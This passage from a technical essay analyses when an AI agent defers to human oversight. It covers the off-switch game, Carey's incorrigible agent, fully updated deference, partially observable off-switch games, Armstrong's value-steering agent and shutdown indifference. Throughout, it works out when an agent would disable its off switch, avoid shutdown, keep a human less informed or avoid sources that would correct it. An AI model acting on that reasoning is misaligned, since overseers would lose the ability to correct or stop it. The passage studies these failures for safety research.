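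Recent experiments partly support this reply, because the quality of the beliefs often mattered more than the rule for choosing questions. When BED-LLM used GPT-4o's beliefs without removing those that conflicted with earlier answers, its success with animals fell from 93% to 25%. When it kept the corrected beliefs but chose questions by answer entropy, it still succeeded 88% of the time. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, the scores of four rules based on information gain or uncertainty differed by at most 0.04 on a 1-to-5 scale.

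However, these tests provide little evidence about decisions with unequal stakes. In Twenty Questions, every wrong guess counts the same, so an agent gains nothing by considering how bad each mistake would be. More samples can also make an approximate VOI more accurate, whereas entropy does not reflect the size of a loss however much computation the agent uses. The reply is therefore most convincing when decisions have similar stakes and the posterior is poor.

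An agent can also combine the approaches. If it has wrongly ruled out that the owner wants her papers, it would compute a VOI of zero for asking her, but a rule to ask before shredding would still make it consult her. The rule would also have to require the agent to accept her answer, since it would otherwise treat "keep them" as a mistake, given its posterior.

The table compares the rules, with one-step VOI for reference.

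| Rule | Computation | Memory | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step VOI | Best act after every possible answer | Posterior or particles | Correct posterior, human model and utilities | On average, no worse than acting at once | Misses questions that are useful only together |
| Expected information gain | Entropy of the answers | Posterior or particles | Correct posterior and human model | At least 63% of the best information gain for a set of questions, if answers are independent given the utility function | Asks about irrelevant facts |
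| Entropy or confidence threshold | One comparison, once the agent has a score | One threshold | Score reflects the chance of error | None in general | Wrong threshold for the stakes or cost |
| Ensemble disagreement | One run of each network or head | Several networks or heads | Members differ where they may be wrong | None in general | Shared mistakes look like certainty |
| Range of probabilities | Bounds for every act | A set of probability functions | True probability lies in the set | An act that is best throughout the set is best for the true probability | Range stays wide or grows with evidence |
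| Single reward model | One run of the network | One network | Reward stays accurate during optimization | None in general | Exploits errors in the reward |
| Minimax regret | Often hard; easier in special cases | Set of utility functions or bounds | Set contains the true function | Limits the loss compared with the best act | Remote possibilities decide the choice |
| Inverse reward design | Sampling, then planning for the worst case | Written objective and sampled functions | Objective worked where the designer tested it | Worst-case value over the sampled functions | Finds no safe act when everything is unfamiliar |
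| Quantilizer | Ranking or sampling actions | Base distribution | Base actions are fairly safe | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | Mediocre acts; guarantee weakens over many steps |
| Fixed rule | A simple check | A short list | Designer foresaw the important cases | Only that the agent follows the rule | Needless questions and loopholes |

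## What approximation does to deference

A rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" protects the owner only if the agent also accepts her answer. VOI reasoning seems to give the agent a reason to accept it. If the owner tries to stop the agent, her decision is evidence about her utility function, and an agent trying to maximize that function should want the evidence. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and some have hoped that uncertainty about values would be enough to make an agent corrigible.

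### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can take an action at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the action's utility to the human, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and let shutdown have a utility of 0.

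Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only when U isn't negative, so

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as high as the value of acting or of stopping. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Because the human's choice reveals the sign of U, this is the same reasoning that shows VOI can't be negative, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe.

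In the storage room example, shutdown means the papers stay in storage. Compared with that, discarding them gains 6 if the owner doesn't want them and loses 46 if she does. Discarding at once is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 46 = 0.8, and waiting for an owner who never errs is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The difference, 4.6, is the value of perfect information from the original example.

### A human who makes mistakes

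For any human, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of utility U. If the owner decides correctly 80% of the time, Δ is 2.6, which again equals the VOI. At 54% accuracy both are zero.

When the owner's answer is less than 54% reliable, its VOI stays at zero because the agent can ignore it, but Δ is negative because an agent that has handed over the decision can't. If the owner is guessing, waiting is worth only 0.4, so Δ is −0.4. VOI therefore always gives the agent a reason to listen to free advice, but it gives a reason to obey only if the agent would have followed the advice anyway.

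When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U, and a correction means she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. With a rational human and μ = 1, Δ is 0.40 when σ = 2 but only 0.004 when σ = 0.5. A confident robot will therefore bypass a person who is slightly unreliable or whose approval takes a little time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends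 on just five statistics.

A designer could try to strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Errors in the agent's beliefs

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is good or bad that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command from someone who makes mistakes. The answer depends largely on whether the agent's beliefs are right.

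Suppose the agent's approximate posterior has dropped the possibility that the owner wants the papers, so the agent thinks discarding them is certain to gain 6. If it believes the owner never errs, waiting is also worth 6, so Δ is zero. If it believes she is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4.8 and Δ is −1.2. The agent would then rather disable its off switch than risk a mistaken veto, although waiting is really worth 3.4 and acting only 0.8. An agent that represents its belief by a few random draws could easily make this error.

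An approximation can stop the agent from deferring even if it doesn't lose the candidate completely. With an owner who is right 80% of the time, the agent prefers acting to waiting whenever it puts the probability that she wants the papers below 3.2%. An overconfident method that shrinks this probability from 10% to 3% would therefore make it act without waiting. A wrong model of the human can have the same effect even when the posterior is exact. If the agent thinks the owner is guessing when she is right 80% of the time, it bypasses her and gives up 2.6.

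*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows θ. In 10% of games, the agent's reward function has the wrong sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. Adding a shutdown command makes no difference. The faulty agent causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

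This agent is still uncertain about θ and can learn from the human's advice. But shutdown isn't the best act under any value of θ it considers, so no evidence will make it stop. Carey says a trivial change to the example would let a wrong prior cause the same problem. He also points out that exact reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations. Those approximations would need to be free of bugs and leave the agent able to learn whatever might matter later. He concludes that the off-switch theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

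If the designer hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown command, the human's expected payoff in Carey's game is 0.9. Obeying then requires no VOI calculation, but the faulty agent has a motive to avoid any situation in which the command works. If it can do so, it will, and the expected payoff is negative again.

Another safeguard is for the agent to obey for a fixed number of steps, then check whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey objects that an agent protected against some errors in its model will remain incorrigible when the model has others. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, the agent knows what the human has observed and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A bounded agent could rarely be sure that either of these conditions held.

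### When the agent has nothing left to learn

More samples might restore a dropped candidate, and a corrected reward function would repair Carey's agent, but neither would solve the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an agent considers three possible utility functions and believes that people generally act on the right one. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and infers that the first function is wrong. It can't tell which of the others is right, but it expects the programmers to serve the right one after switching it off, so it lets them proceed. The agent can defer in this way even if the programmers are less capable than it is, as long as an outcome that is good under one function is poor under the others. If a compromise does fairly well under all of them, the agent may prefer to pursue the compromise itself.

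But the agent can also watch people until it knows which function is right, then pursue that function directly. If it is more capable than they are, it expects this to work better than leaving the task to them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't learn or act while it is off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could have this effect. Suppose the owner's old letters would show, with 95% reliability, whether she wants the papers. An agent that disables its switch, reads the letters and then decides expects 4.9, compared with 3.4 if it leaves the decision to an owner who is right 80% of the time. After reading the letters, it has no reason to consult her, because neither answer would change its decision.

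If a designer made the agent believe that it can't learn from human behaviour, the agent would treat a person reaching for the off switch as uninformative and would have no reason to let her press it. It would instead maximize the average of its candidate goals as if that average were a fixed goal.

Changing the model of the human doesn't remove the difficulty:

- If she knows her own utility function and knows about the agent, she should simply send it the function, which no real person can write down.
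- If she doesn't know that the agent is learning from her, it can gain by arranging revealing situations for her, such as staged moral dilemmas.
- If the agent can study her brain directly, it may learn to predict all her choices and stop consulting her.
- If she discovers her values gradually, the agent has a reason to keep her around for longer, but also to control what she experiences.
- If she is unsure only about mathematics, she could give the agent a formula for her utility and let it do the calculation, but she would still have to write the formula.

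In the discussion under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, one participant replies that an agent with the right prior and likelihood would be "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, but it would also do what they want. It wouldn't have to learn their values perfectly, since a household robot can be useful without finding the best cleaning schedule.

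This reply is sound on its own assumptions. If an agent is correctly 99.9% sure that the owner doesn't want the papers, letting an 80% reliable owner decide lowers expected utility by about 1.2. But people may be unable to tell this agent from Carey's faulty one, since both are confident and resist shutdown. Approximation makes the faulty kind more likely, because an agent whose posterior has collapsed onto one candidate expects to learn nothing more, even if that candidate is wrong.

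### Private information and limited communication

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a rational human who shares the agent's payoff.

In their File Deletion Game, only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which system its code fits. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). If the agent always waits for approval, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an expected payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the expected payoff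 rises to 1.75, because old code then also runs on the old system, where the user would have blocked it.

If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or the agent can tell her everything it has observed, then it is optimal for the agent to always wait. When neither condition fully holds, giving the human more information can make the agent wait less, and so can allowing more communication. A variant of the storage room example shows the effect of communication. The owner knows who is moving in, and only the agent has opened the box. The table gives the utility of discarding the box relative to storing it, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

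| Moving in | Books | Toys | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandson and daughter | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Grandson only | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Daughter only | 3 | 5 | −2 |

If the agent can't describe the contents, its best policy is always to wait, and the owner lets it discard the box unless both relatives are coming. This is worth 1.33 on average. If the agent can send either of two signals, the best plan is to use one for toys and the other for tools, and to discard books without asking. That raises the average to 1.67. If the agent always waited, books would have to share a signal with something else, and the average would be at most 1.56. With a third signal, always waiting is best again, and the average is 1.78.

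Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message can take an agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. In optimal play, extra communication never lowers the expected payoff, so the human can lose control without losing expected utility, but they warn that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so real players may not find it. If the human ignores what the agent's decision to wait implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and the agent may then prefer to keep her less informed.

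### An agent that steers what it learns

An agent that does listen to people may still try to influence what they tell it. Armstrong imagines an agent that is equally unsure whether to value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it already knows that people will say "cakes" if it asks which to value. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and causing three deaths is worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be eager to ask and get the same answer.

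To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected future probability of any utility function. An agent that knows what people will say must therefore adopt now the belief it would hold after hearing them. This requirement is the condition E[b′] = b from Good's theorem, applied to everything the agent might do.

An agent may still avoid a reliable source even if the average probability of each utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent thinks two things are equally likely to be the right one to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. If it learns only which is easier, it expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source will also tell it that the harder option is the right one, it expects only 1, so it avoids the source. The average probability of each utility function is still one half, because either option could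 turn out to be the harder one. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact the agent might learn.

Approximate inference can break the condition by accident, as in the earlier example of a language model that raised its probability of "keep" after one answer but didn't lower it after the other.

### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong also proposes an agent that pursues one utility function until people change it, and then pursues the new one. The agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. To make it indifferent to shutdown, the designer gives it as much utility for stopping as it would have expected from continuing.

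The agent doesn't need to compute VOI, because its reason to accept shutdown doesn't depend on what the human's decision reveals. But it needs to estimate the value of continuing, which can be difficult. If the compensation for shutdown is slightly above that value, the agent has a reason to provoke a shutdown, and if it is slightly below, the agent has a reason to avoid one.

Even when the estimate is exact, a small incentive can break the agent's indifference. In one of Carey's examples, the agent can earn a trivial reward by bypassing its shutdown button, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. It takes the reward because it loses nothing by doing so. If a designer told the agent to defer whenever two options are equally good, it would defer wherever the button works and lose most of its autonomy, because stopping is always as good as the best alternative under exact compensation.

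Indifference also removes the agent's reason to ask what people want. One variant would subtract the value of each observation's information from the agent's utility, so that the agent had no motive to use people as sources of information. But the agent would then have to calculate that value, which a bounded agent is trying to avoid.

### Putting deference first

Designers can also reward deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training an agent to defer, and penalizing it for avoiding shutdown, might make corrigibility stable. The agent wouldn't have to calculate VOI, but the designer would be relying on a learned habit to carry over to new situations.

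Nayebi, who argues for a short list of objectives because agreeing on many takes too much communication, puts deference at the top of his list. Waiting for approval scores 1, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. Below deference come keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. With weights α₁ to α₅ in that order, and task utilities no larger than B in size, one of his conditions is

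α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅

The agent gains 2α₁ on the first objective by waiting instead of acting. Under the condition, this exceeds the most it could gain from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined.

The agent therefore waits without computing VOI, whatever it believes about the owner's values. Even if it has dropped the possibility that she wants the papers, she still makes the decision herself and gets the 3.4. But the agent also waits when she is guessing, which lowers expected utility from 0.8 to 0.4. It asks for approval even when no answer could help. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting without describing the code would reduce the payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, so his proof of benefit also assumes a vigilant human who stops the agent whenever she expects stopping to be better.

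His guarantee allows for some approximation. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are safety margins set by the weights. If each margin is 10 and each error is 0.1, the limit is 15%. The model error here is the largest error over all possible histories, so a learned objective that is accurate on average could still fail to meet the assumption. Nayebi's 2026 version also penalizes the agent for changing its own objectives or getting people to change them, which addresses one form of steering.

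The guarantee over many rounds is much narrower. In the 2025 version, every safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅. The required ordering of the weights makes S more than five times the smallest margin, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. The proof therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away less than 1/11 as much as the same reward now.
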